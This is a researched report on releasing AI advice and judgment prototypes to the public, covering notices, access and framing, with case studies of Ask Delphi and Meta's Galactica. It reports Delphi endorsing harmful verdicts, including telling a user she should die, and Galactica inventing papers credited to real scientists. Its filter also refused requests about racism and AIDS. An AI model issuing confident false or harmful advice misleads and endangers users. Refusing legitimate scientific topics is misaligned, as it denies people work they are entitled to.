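# Public release of research prototypes that give advice or judgments

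## What a research prototype is and what its makers decide at release

A research prototype is an AI system that its makers built to study a question, even if the public later uses it for something else. A public demo is a web page where anyone can try one. Since 2016, companies, universities and research institutes have put prototypes online that write scientific prose, hold conversations or make moral judgments. Delphi, which makes moral judgments, was opened to the public alongside the paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The public often took the prototypes' answers more seriously than the makers had intended. The makers responded with warnings, access limits and new wording. It is easier to show that users saw these safeguards than that the safeguards changed their behavior.

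### Language models and why researchers put them online

Most of these prototypes are language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to build an answer. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its weights, the learned numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. They usually then train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. The program can produce an answer without looking up any facts, though some systems come with a search tool.

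One result is hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or has no source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to scoring. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. If that is right, developers can manage hallucination and tell users about it but cannot eliminate it.

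Researchers who want to share a model have two main options, and *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) considers both for an imaginary chatbot. They can publish the weights, which lets other people run the model themselves. Running it takes technical skill, so the audience is mostly specialists. Or they can put up a demo, which keeps the model on their own servers, where they can limit the number of visitors and shut it down. But the visitors are then members of the general public, who may have little idea what such a system can and cannot do, and the researchers have very little control over how they interpret it.

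*The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), by Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues at Meta AI, lists the usual motives for releasing a demo. Labs want chat logs and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to improve the next model. They also want the public to find failures that only appear at scale, since small controlled tests of chatbots had proved unreliable. Finally, they want to show off their work or make the research more transparent. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes how Meta's researchers trained on conversations from their own demo, whose visitors had accepted terms allowing selected chats to be released for research.

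Keeping a prototype closed has disadvantages too. When Google's researchers described their chatbot Meena in 2020, they cited safety as a reason for not offering an outside demo. They did not publish the model either, and Dinan and colleagues point out that other researchers then had trouble reproducing the work.

### Notice, access and framing

Anyone who puts a prototype online has to decide what notice to give users, who can use it, and how to name and present it.

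Notices vary in strength. An AI label says only that the user is dealing with an AI or with AI-written text. A disclaimer adds that the output may be wrong, or that nobody should use it for some purpose. Click-through terms are conditions that a user must accept before the system answers. For a demo, Dinan and colleagues suggest a short statement of who is responsible for the model, what it is for, what harm it might do and how to report a problem. They advise against the full technical documentation that specialists would get, because most people skim long notices. The notice can also appear in the model's own answers, where its wording matters. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers by 41 models to questions about mental health treatment. Of these answers, 85% included a recommendation to see a professional, but only 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified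 to give medical advice. A user could easily mistake the recommendation for politeness and never see the disclaimer.

Makers have more options for access than for any other release decision. Restricted access means release only to chosen or registered users, through a waitlist, application, trial or private testing. Staged release widens the audience in steps, with time to observe between them. Even for a small demo, Dinan and colleagues propose a minimum age, a password, a cap on the number of visitors and a trial run with people who resemble the intended audience. Each of these measures also reduces the number of strangers who might find failures, and finding failures was a large part of the reason for having a demo.

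Framing covers the name, claims, wording and presentation that tell users what kind of thing is answering. Of the three decisions, it is the easiest to make without noticing. People who know nothing else about a system have to judge it by whatever stands out in its description, which is why *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tests whether the choice among those labels matters. Pictures matter too. Behrooz and colleagues had forty people talk to the same chatbot, half of them with a simple abstract face on the screen. The group with the face rated the chatbot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5, and the other group rated it at 2.5. Most participants did not think the face had affected them. The study was small and many of the other ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, but one point is a large difference given that the model was the same.

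### Why advice and judgments are a special case

A user can check a demo's photo caption by looking at the photo. Advice is harder to check, and a moral judgment is harder still, because the answer comes as a verdict. The tests in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) show that Delphi's output could be as short as "It's ok" or "It's not ok", which leaves the reader no reasoning steps to inspect. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi offered a prescriptive judgment on any situation.

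People can even infer advice that the system didn't give. Dinan and colleagues reprint a case from an earlier experiment in which a participant told Apple's assistant Siri that he was taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock. The participant concluded that he could drink until then, and the experimenters classed the potential harm as death.

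The second difficulty is checking the advice. Economists call expert services credence goods because buyers often cannot judge their quality even after the purchase. A patient or a tenant goes to an expert because they lack the knowledge they would need to check the expert's advice. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studies language models as new suppliers in these markets. When a model cites nothing, users also face what *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) calls a "source barrier", because they have no document to read.

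*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 first-person accounts on Reddit from people who had used AI on a legal problem of their own. Only 17.3% of the accounts mentioned independently checking the AI's advice, and for more than half of those, the checking included asking another language model. The true share is probably higher, since some people surely checked without writing about it. Separately, in about a fifth of the threads, people asked other Reddit users about the AI's advice while there was still time to act on the replies.

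When a university or health charity puts its name on a prototype, users may extend to the software a reputation that the institution earned by other means. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people at a German university that offered a chatbot under its own logo. Among the 116 who regularly used both that chatbot and ChatGPT, average trust was 3.60 out of 5 for the university's and 3.08 for ChatGPT. They also reported noticing fewer hallucinations in the university's. But both ran on GPT-4o by default, and when the researchers put fifty trick questions to each, the university's chatbot answered 25 falsely and ChatGPT 19. Fifty questions are too few to rank them, though the results show no sign of the greater accuracy that users perceived.

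The logo may not have caused the trust gap. The university's system also had stronger privacy protection and no warning beside the chat, and the gap did not reappear between people who each used only one of the two systems. The result is consistent with an institution's name increasing trust but does not prove it.

People do not accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises research in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after a twenty-minute conversation, but seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. If a chatbot gives only a verdict, people have no justification to find fault with.

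### Doubting an answer and rejecting it

This report defines three terms, following the distinction between doubt and behaviour in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which may or may not reveal the error. Reliance is whether the advice changes what the user decides.

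Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately. Someone can trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust it and use it anyway.

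A disclaimer can protect users only by making them more skeptical. A skeptical user still has to check the advice, find the error, and act on it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), researchers told fifteen people that they would be testing a new cybersecurity chatbot, then secretly switched it to bad advice for the last two tasks. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. The study had no comparison group, and participants in a study may feel obliged to do what the screen says, but knowing that the chatbot was new and being tested clearly did not protect most of them.

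A standing disclaimer is the same above every answer, right or wrong, so it can make people follow the advice less but can't help them identify which answers to reject. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) states that appropriate reliance needs cues that vary from case to case.

An invented example shows what that does to the numbers. A system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right.

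| Invented figures | Right answers followed (of 70) | Wrong answers followed (of 30) | Appropriate responses (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 60 | 24 | 60 + 6 = 66 |
| With disclaimer | 50 | 20 | 50 + 10 = 60 |

Without a disclaimer, users follow 24 of the 30 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%. With it, they follow 20, and the rate drops to 67%. But they also reject 20 right answers instead of 10, so the total of appropriate responses falls from 66 to 60. The disclaimer reduces following by one sixth for both right and wrong answers. Users become warier but no better at telling the two apart, and since most of the answers are right, most of the extra rejections are mistakes.

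Whether the disclaimer does more harm than good depends on how accurate the system is and how harmful each kind of error is, which the table leaves out. If the system got only 30 questions right and people followed its answers at the same rates, the disclaimer would raise the number of appropriate responses from about 40 to about 45, because blanket suspicion suits a system that is usually wrong. The disclaimer prevented four bad decisions and caused ten needless rejections, so it is still worthwhile if following a wrong answer does more than two and a half times the harm of rejecting a right one. That is plainly the case for the man with the painkillers, but not for somebody choosing a restaurant.

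Mishra and colleagues asked 240 participants whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while another also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The second group followed more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). It still scored higher overall (66.9% against 61.8%) because it agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, and always following the AI would have scored 75%.

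These tallies count a user as following the advice even if that user would have given the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis report that many newer experiments therefore record people's own answers before showing them the AI's. The tallies also work best for yes-or-no questions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the accept-or-reject count to older systems that output a single label, whereas a chatbot's long answer can be partly right, and a user can accept the wrong part.

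A fall in trust does not mean that a disclaimer worked, because trust can change while behaviour stays the same. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after a live chat with an AI, a live chat with another person, or no advice. Participants rated the AI far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in average donations were small enough to be chance. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

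Nobody can say which donation in the donation study was correct. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice generally, that there may be no single right answer. Researchers can measure whether a moral verdict changed someone's mind, but they cannot count how many verdicts were right without first settling the moral questions themselves.

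## Ask Delphi: a moral judgment demo, 2021

Ask Delphi was a web page where visitors typed in a situation, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", and got back a short verdict, in this case "It's rude". The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, put the page online on 14 October 2021 to let people try Delphi, its prototype for predicting moral judgments. AI2 intended the page mainly for AI researchers, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, but it drew about three million queries in a few weeks. Many people took it for an attempt to build a new moral authority. AI2 kept the page open and changed its wording, its warnings and the software behind it.

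### How Delphi worked

The researchers began with T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. They first trained it on questions about everyday common sense, because judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing what electricity does. Then they trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that each pair a situation with a judgment.

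Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the judgments. Many of the situations they judged came from the Dear Abby advice column and from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the researchers' paper, confirms that Reddit posts supplied situations, though GeekWire called the Reddit connection a misunderstanding.

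The 1.7 million examples in the Norm Bank come from a smaller number of human opinions. About 1.45 million of them are based on the 292,000 rules of thumb in its largest source, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The researchers turned each rule into several examples by rephrasing it as a question, adding background or reversing it.

For each situation, Delphi produced a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "It's okay". If the visitor typed a claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", it produced agreement or disagreement instead. Either way, the output was a prediction of what the workers would have written. The model had no separate step for finding a moral principle and applying it.

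*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, reports 92.8% agreement between the model and crowdworkers on examples held back from training. For that figure, the team showed each sampled answer to three workers and counted it as correct if most of them found it plausible. On a stricter test, where the model had to match the original annotators' choice among three labels, it scored 80.4%. Most of its errors confused "good" with "discretionary", and merging those two labels raised the score to 93.5%.

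Agreement was lower on real visitors' questions, at a little over 80% according to GeekWire, which didn't explain who had scored the answers or how. A drop is expected because the held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples and had been rewritten in the same way, whereas visitors could type anything, and many were trying to trip the system up. If the figure holds for all three million queries, roughly half a million or more got an answer that the scorers would have rejected.

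Delphi was good at taking context into account. A few extra words often changed its verdict in the way most people would expect, but the same sensitivity led to its most notorious failure. Its verdict on genocide changed from wrong to okay when users added "if it makes everybody happy". The table below shows how small changes affected other answers. Some pairs come from the researchers and the others from press reports: Metz (2021), in *Can a machine learn morality?*, The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) and Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022).

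| Input | Verdict | Changed input | Verdict | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear | Wrong | Killing a bear to save a child | Okay | Jiang and colleagues |
| Ignoring a phone call from my friend | Rude | The same, after a fight with the friend | Okay | *Can Machines Learn Morality?* |
| Practicing drums at 12:15pm | Okay | Practicing drums at 12:30pm | Rude | *Can Machines Learn Morality?* |
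| Killing one person to save 100 | Should | Killing one person to save 101 | Should not | Metz |
| Drunk driving | Wrong | Having a few beers while driving because it hurts no one | Okay | The Verge |
| Telling a Christian that God does not exist | Okay | Telling a Muslim that God does not exist | Wrong | Nautilus |

Only the first two changes are sensible. According to the researchers, harmless phrases that usually accompany good deeds can flip the verdict on a bad one. In the training examples, a stated benefit often does excuse an action that would otherwise be wrong. The model learned that pattern but had no reliable way to weigh the benefit against the harm. A visitor who asked only one question from each pair would have seen no sign that a trivial change could reverse the answer.

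### How AI2 changed the page

The launch page described Delphi as "a computational model for descriptive ethics", meaning people's moral judgments on everyday situations. Downes (2021) copied this description in *Ask Delphi*, a blog post from three days after the launch. Few visitors were likely to know the term descriptive ethics, which is the study of what people believe about right and wrong, and the rest of the presentation suggested something grander. The name came from the ancient Greek oracle, and when somebody asked about having an abortion, the reply was "Delphi says: you should". Each answer had a link for sharing it on Twitter, so a verdict could reach people who had never seen the page's description.

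Delphi's bad answers spread quickly. The Verge found that Delphi approved a white supremacist slogan and judged "making pancakes" rude when "without apologizing" was added. The AI Incident Database's *Research Prototype AI, Delphi, Reportedly Gave Racially Biased Answers on Ethics* dates the incident to 22 October, eight days after the launch.

AI2 first responded with a disclaimer. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, philosophers at the University of Pittsburgh, write in the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* that it appeared within days. The Verge's October report quotes a notice that the program was "intended to study the promises and limitations of machine ethics". The notice told visitors what the researchers wanted from the demo but not what to do with its answers.

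AI2 also appears to have removed a feature within the first weeks. Visitors had been able to enter two statements and see which one Delphi rated as more morally acceptable. In one comparison, it rated being straight as more acceptable than being gay. The Verge noticed that the feature no longer worked, and the researchers later wrote that Delphi was not intended for comparing situations.

The demo then added click-through terms. Visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything, and the terms warned that Delphi could still produce offensive statements. In a change of emphasis since October, they described the demo as a way to investigate the promises "and more importantly, the limitations" of modeling moral judgments.

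By the time Metz reported on Delphi for *The New York Times* in November, AI2 had rewritten the page again. It now called Delphi "a research prototype designed to model people's moral judgments" and used "speculates" instead of "says". A new, much more direct disclaimer read, "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans". In January 2022 Nautilus found another notice beside each answer, saying that the responses were "automatically extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers". This was probably the most useful notice, because it told visitors whose opinions they were getting and that perhaps nobody had judged their particular case.

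The researchers also added filters to correct racist, sexist and other toxic output, and the version number went from 1.0 to 1.0.4. Allen and Karlan noticed that Delphi no longer classed violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as wrong, although they still found its output laughable. In a far more serious case, a software developer asked Delphi whether she should die so as not to burden her friends and family, and it answered that she should. Metz wrote that an updated version might answer differently. Delphi could not distinguish a sincere question of this kind from a test, and a general notice about research would have been a poor safeguard for a person who meant it.

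Only the filters, the software updates and the removal of the comparison feature changed what Delphi could output. The checkboxes added a step before the first question, and the other changes affected only the text that visitors read. AI2's publicity did not always match that text. In its December newsletter, AI2 (2021) still described Delphi as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes", although the page already carried a notice not to use the output as advice.

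The framing of the research changed more slowly. The launch paper was titled *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms* (2021). The July 2022 revision was retitled *Can Machines Learn Morality?* and called the project an experiment. By 2025, Jiang and colleagues were describing Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgments "of US participants" and saying it was "not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions.

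AI2 also published a blog post about the episode in which, Allen and Karlan report, the researchers admitted mistakes and said they were surprised by how hard people had tried to expose Delphi's limits. Allen and Karlan found that surprise hard to excuse, since Microsoft had already pulled its chatbot Tay within 24 hours over racist and sexist tweets. The post also listed open research questions, including which moral principles AI systems pick up during training. Researchers at Canada's National Research Council took up that question in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*.

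GeekWire reported that AI2 was also adjusting its review process for new public programs, but did not explain what the reviewers would check, so it is unclear whether the new process would have caught Delphi's problems. A trial run with outsiders, which Dinan and colleagues recommended for demos the same year, might well have turned up the genocide answer, since strangers found it quickly after the launch.

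The demo was still online in July 2022, by which time it had received more than four million queries. It is unclear whether it still works in 2026. In early 2022, outsiders could question Delphi through the web page but could not obtain the model. The 2025 paper links to a public repository containing the code and models, while the Norm Bank is available by request form and only for research. People with the technical skill can now run Delphi themselves, without AI2's checkboxes or the notice beside each answer unless they add them.

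### Whether a disclaimer can make a verdict descriptive

The researchers' main defense was that Delphi describes morality and does not prescribe it. They contrasted "People think abandoning babies is bad," a descriptive claim that a survey could confirm, with "Abandoning babies is bad," a normative claim about what people ought to do.

The researchers trained Delphi on examples instead of writing rules because they did not think scientists should choose moral principles for everyone, and because machines at the time were poor at applying abstract principles to messy situations. They also saw a precedent in a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's judgments about particular cases and look for the patterns behind them.

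In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reject the defense that Delphi is descriptive. They argue that a moral judgment is normative because it ranks actions or states of the world as better or worse. In their view, a descriptive project would report what a population believed and justify its methods against those of existing surveys, whereas Delphi produces new judgments on situations its annotators never saw. They quote AI2's disclaimer in a footnote, but in their view it cannot help, because providing ethical judgments is normative "regardless of context".

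The researchers replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981. The survey publishes the most common answers in each country, and nobody assumes that its staff endorse them. The researchers argue in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that Delphi's outputs can be read the same way. Concluding that you should not do something because most people think it is wrong takes a further argument, which the researchers do not make.

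The comparison with a survey shows that one can report moral opinions without endorsing them, but it fits the Ask Delphi page less well. A survey report names the population and gives the share of people who held each view, while an answer such as "It's rude" does neither. If 55% of annotators would call something wrong and 45% would call it fine, a survey would show that split, but a model that outputs the most likely judgment would show only "It's wrong". The notice that Nautilus saw helped by naming the population, but visitors still could not see how far people disagreed. The researchers' ideas for future work include answers that show a spread of opinion.

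The Delphi team included training data chosen to counter racism and sexism, filtered the output and tested the model against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They acknowledge that their evaluation uses prescriptive standards. These measures were sensible for a page open to everyone, but they make it harder to present Delphi's answers as a plain report of what people think, because survey staff do not correct their respondents' morals.

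Even an accurate report of the majority view can influence people. The researchers cite work showing that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others try to avoid it. So a visitor could understand where Delphi's answer came from and still move toward the majority view. Nobody tested whether this happened on the Ask Delphi page.

Talat and colleagues' claim is also too strong, because the wording does matter. If the page had printed "Most of our US annotators would probably call this rude", the model and its calculation could have stayed the same, but the sentence would have been a prediction about annotators, which AI2 could have checked by asking them. An anthropologist can likewise report a taboo without telling readers to observe it. AI2 was therefore right to look at the wording.

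But "speculates" was an odd fix. AI2 wanted to prevent a misunderstanding about what kind of claim Delphi was making, and the new verb only lowered the confidence of the claim. "Delphi speculates: you should" is still an instruction to the visitor. A sentence about what annotators would say would have matched the researchers' defense much better.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgments, and better wording would not answer that objection. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be close to the true weight, but moral questions have no comparable measurement to check the average against, and majorities can be prejudiced. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which has majority support in some parts of Europe. A model could predict that majority's opinion perfectly and still give terrible advice. They add that nobody is accountable for the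 average view, since it may not be the view of any individual annotator.

The researchers accept much of this. Rawls later argued that ethical theory must "work from both ends", with principles of justice correcting the patterns found in people's judgments, and the researchers think machine ethics needs the same combination. Olson similarly argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a purely descriptive system can produce ethical outputs only through luck in its inputs.

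To test the combination, Jiang and colleagues built an experimental version that checks Delphi's predictions against one another and against ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill". Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult, morally charged questions from the demo and fell by 2.0% on Norm Bank examples. The written rules helped on the questions that had embarrassed AI2, but somebody had to choose them, which the researchers had originally hoped to avoid.

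For *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, the Canadian team turned standard psychology questionnaires into statements that Delphi could judge. Delphi's answers put care and fairness ahead of authority, purity and loyalty. That ordering is more typical of liberals than of conservatives in North America, and Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the US population. The result supports the claim that Delphi reflects its annotators, and it also means that the page's phrase "people's moral judgments" was too broad.

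The Canadian team found that Delphi agreed with none of the statements that harm can be acceptable for the greater good. Yet Delphi had told a psychologist quoted by Metz that he should kill one person to save 100. The two tests used different wording and may have been run on different versions of the software. Still, the conflicting results are a reason to be cautious about treating any single answer as the view of a population or as a principle that Delphi applies consistently.

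### What the public's questions contributed

Keeping the demo open gave the researchers a large record of what people ask a moral judgment machine, which the Norm Bank lacked. They selected 78,131 queries, including about 13,000 on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other social identities such as religion and nationality. At least three workers reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. When the workers disagreed, the researchers kept the conflicting answers. The reviews produced about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, which the researchers added to the original training data to make an improved model, Delphi+.

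Delphi's developers tested Delphi and Delphi+ on 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined each right with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Any answer that failed to affirm a right counted as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.30% (about 105 errors), and Delphi+'s was 0.68% (about 55).

The largest improvement was on statements about socioeconomic status, such as those about poor or homeless people, where the error rate fell from 6.07% to 2.02%. The rate for statements about religion rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, although percentages that small can represent only a few answers. Delphi+ did about as well as the original on ordinary Norm Bank examples.

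The test's wording bears on the dispute about description, because "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a statement about the world as it is, and in some places it might be false. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the original Delphi's error rate dropped to 0.19%, and Delphi+'s was 0.14%. So a good part of the bias counted in the first test may have been a pessimistic description of how the world treats poor people. The researchers still counted it as bias, which is a reasonable but normative choice for a system that the public may consult.

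It is also unclear how much of the improvement required an open demo, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on the same number of questions written by staff or a small group of invited testers. The 78,131 queries were about 2% of the four million the demo had received by July 2022, so a smaller trial might have supplied many of the common ones. But finding rare failures takes many people trying many odd sentences.

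The public release also helped outsiders such as the Canadian team, which relied on the web page for its study. If AI2 had kept the prototype closed, it would have avoided the ridicule, but its researchers' own tests would have been almost the only evidence of what Delphi had learned.

Allen and Karlan point out that most of the coverage left out people who used Delphi in good faith. The people who found the worst answers were looking for them. Someone who asked sincerely about a phone call or a lunch invitation would usually have got a sensible reply and might never have discovered how easily the verdict could change. Allen and Karlan suspect that such users were more likely to credit the "moral oracle" with some authority, despite the disclaimers. This is plausible, and it would mean that the public mockery gave a misleading picture of the risk, since the visitors who shared absurd answers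 already knew not to trust the system.

There is little direct evidence on whether people followed Delphi's advice. GeekWire reported that many people thought AI2 was building a moral authority, which Yejin Choi, who led the project, called "an irrational response". That belief doesn't show that they obeyed the prototype, and people who were alarmed by the project may have been especially unlikely to follow its advice. The researchers put warnings on the page because they were concerned that people tend to read intentions into text that a model generates, and that a system like Delphi could end up as a moral authority.

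Nobody measured whether those warnings changed how visitors used the answers. The published accounts cover AI2's changes, the number of queries and the model's scores, but they don't compare visitors who saw "says" with visitors who saw "speculates". They also don't report how many people read the terms before ticking the boxes, or how many chose not to follow a verdict because of the disclaimer.

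The traffic figures don't show what effect the disclaimer had. Delphi received about three million queries in its first few weeks and only about another million by the following July, but interest in a viral web page fades with or without a disclaimer. The wording, the filters and the press coverage also changed at around the same time, so their effects would have been hard to separate even by comparing the questions people asked before and after. AI2 could have shown different wording to randomly chosen visitors and compared what they asked. To measure reliance, it would also have had to record visitors' plans before and after they saw the verdict.

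## Galactica: a science writing demo, 2022

Galactica was a language model for science that Meta, Facebook's parent company, released on 15 November 2022 with a public demo. Visitors typed in a title or a question and got back an encyclopedia article, a summary of the literature or a formula. Some of the articles were nonsense, and some of the papers they cited did not exist. Meta closed the demo on 17 November but left the model available to download. A year earlier, by contrast, AI2 had kept the Delphi web page open but did not release the model.

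### How Galactica produced citations and formulas

Meta's researchers wanted to help scientists who could no longer keep up with the literature. *Galactica*, by Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), reports that one preprint server alone was receiving 516 papers a day in May 2022. Search engines can direct a reader to papers and encyclopedias, but people still have to write the encyclopedias. The researchers wanted a model that could write reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. They trained it on 48 million papers and smaller collections of code, reference works and scientific databases, and the largest version had 120 billion weights. The model's name came from the Encyclopedia Galactica, a fictional reference work in Isaac Asimov's novels, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

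The researchers put a marker at the start and end of every reference in the training text, and between the markers they wrote the cited paper's title and an author's surname. A sentence mentioning long short-term memory, a type of neural network, would continue with "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter". From millions of papers marked up like this, the model learned that a title and a surname follow an opening marker, and which titles suit which sentences. It wrote references as it wrote all its text, by predicting what was likely to come next, and did not check whether the paper existed. If it had not learned a suitable paper, or if there wasn't one, the most likely continuation was still a title and a surname.

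The researchers knew about this weakness. They had tried identifying each paper by a code but chose titles, which gave more accurate citations, although smaller models were more prone to inventing them. They also wrote that a model may blend facts when it stores them in its weights, and they saw a strong case for adding a search tool in future work.

The table compares the largest version's scores in their tests with those of either the best search program they tried or GPT-3, an OpenAI language model.

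| Test | Galactica | Best alternative shown |
|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine learning concept (644 concepts) | 51.9% | 30.9% (search) |
| Name the paper that introduced a concept from another field (110 concepts) | 69.1% | 17.3% (search) |
| Fill in a missing citation in a real paper (1,869 citations) | 36.6% | 8.2% (search) |
| Write out a well-known equation from its name (434 equations) | 68.2% | 49.0% (GPT-3) |
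| Predict the products of a chemical reaction | 43.1% | 35.1% (GPT-3) |

These were good results for 2022. But when a search program misses, it returns a real paper that is the wrong one, while Galactica could return a paper that nobody had written. The scores don't show how often that happened. The missing-citation test counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the original author's choice, even if it was a real and relevant paper. If the same rate held for a draft with thirty citations, about eleven would match a human author's choices. The other nineteen could be real or invented, and a reader would have to look up all thirty to find out.

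Accuracy on formulas ranged from 83.5% in mathematics to 36.4% in economics. A wrong formula looks as neat as a right one, and people who look up a formula usually don't know it by heart.

Errors are easy to miss in text that looks scientific because readers reasonably treat references and equations as signs of care. Someone who cites a paper has usually at least found it, and someone who writes down an equation has usually copied or derived it. Galactica could produce both without that work. Two researchers writing in The Conversation asked it to explain concepts from their own fields, and it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They could spot the mistakes, but argued that an explanation is no use if only an expert can check it. They also pointed out that published papers lean towards certainty and positive results, and that Galactica combined this bias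 with wrong answers.

### Claims and warnings on the same site

Meta introduced Galactica as a model that "can store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", and said in the launch text that it could summarize academic literature, solve math problems and generate wiki articles. On launch day, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that anyone could type in a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

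The site also had a section on the model's limitations, and each result came with a warning, according to 2022 press coverage that World Culture Pictorial reposted. Ross Taylor, the Galactica paper's lead author, later counted four disclaimers. A visitor who read them would have known that the model could make things up. The linguist Emily Bender joked that Meta was offering access to all of humanity's knowledge while warning people that the model made up its answers.

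It was hard to act on both messages. People ask for an encyclopedia article so they don't have to read all the sources themselves, and checking every sentence against those sources leaves them with most of that work. The page's design also undercut the warnings. LeCun argued that Galactica was not meant for the quick trials people were posting on Twitter. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied that in that case the home page "should not invite them to submit a title for a wiki". Davis was right, since visitors who typed in a title were doing what Meta's home page asked them to do.

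Galactica's best-known failure was a wiki article on the history of bears in space, which nobody was likely to believe. *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (MIT Technology Review, 2022; also in the AI Incident Database) describes that wiki article and a more serious failure: Galactica made up papers and sometimes attributed them to real scientists. These papers were much harder to spot as fakes, because a familiar name is one of the few things a reader can use to judge an unfamiliar reference.

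Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. He reported that every answer was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". The demo's content filter also blocked requests for text about racism and AIDS and displayed a reminder that Galactica was a scientific language model, even though AIDS is a scientific subject.

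### Three days in November

Scientists were sharing bad output within hours of the launch on Tuesday, and Meta had taken the demo down by Thursday. Meta thanked people for trying it, said it had paused the demo for now, and said researchers could still get the models to study them and reproduce the results. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) quotes a blunter tweet from LeCun: "It’s no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

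The researchers had kept the largest version small enough to run on a single server so that more outsiders could use it. When the demo closed, people who needed the web page lost access, but those with the hardware and skill could still run the model without the page's warnings or filter.

Closing the demo made sense as protection against some harms but not others. Simon Greenhill, a professor at the University of Auckland, called Galactica a great service to paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers. A paper mill could still download the model. But closing the demo did protect students who might have mistaken a generated wiki article for fact. A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had acted for this second reason, "to make sure that people were not misled into using it".

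LeCun's main defense was that language models had been around for a while and, despite the worry, people had largely not misused them deliberately. This was a fair reply to Greenhill, but it did not address Black's complaint that Galactica sounded authoritative when it was wrong, which could mislead people who had no bad intentions.

Andrew Ng, a well-known machine learning researcher and teacher, took a position between the two camps. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Ng (2022) praised the research, congratulated the team on withdrawing the demo quickly, and asked people to be less harsh towards them. But he would have preferred Meta to assess the demo's benefits and harms more thoroughly before releasing it, perhaps through limited-access trials in which outsiders tested whether it was useful.

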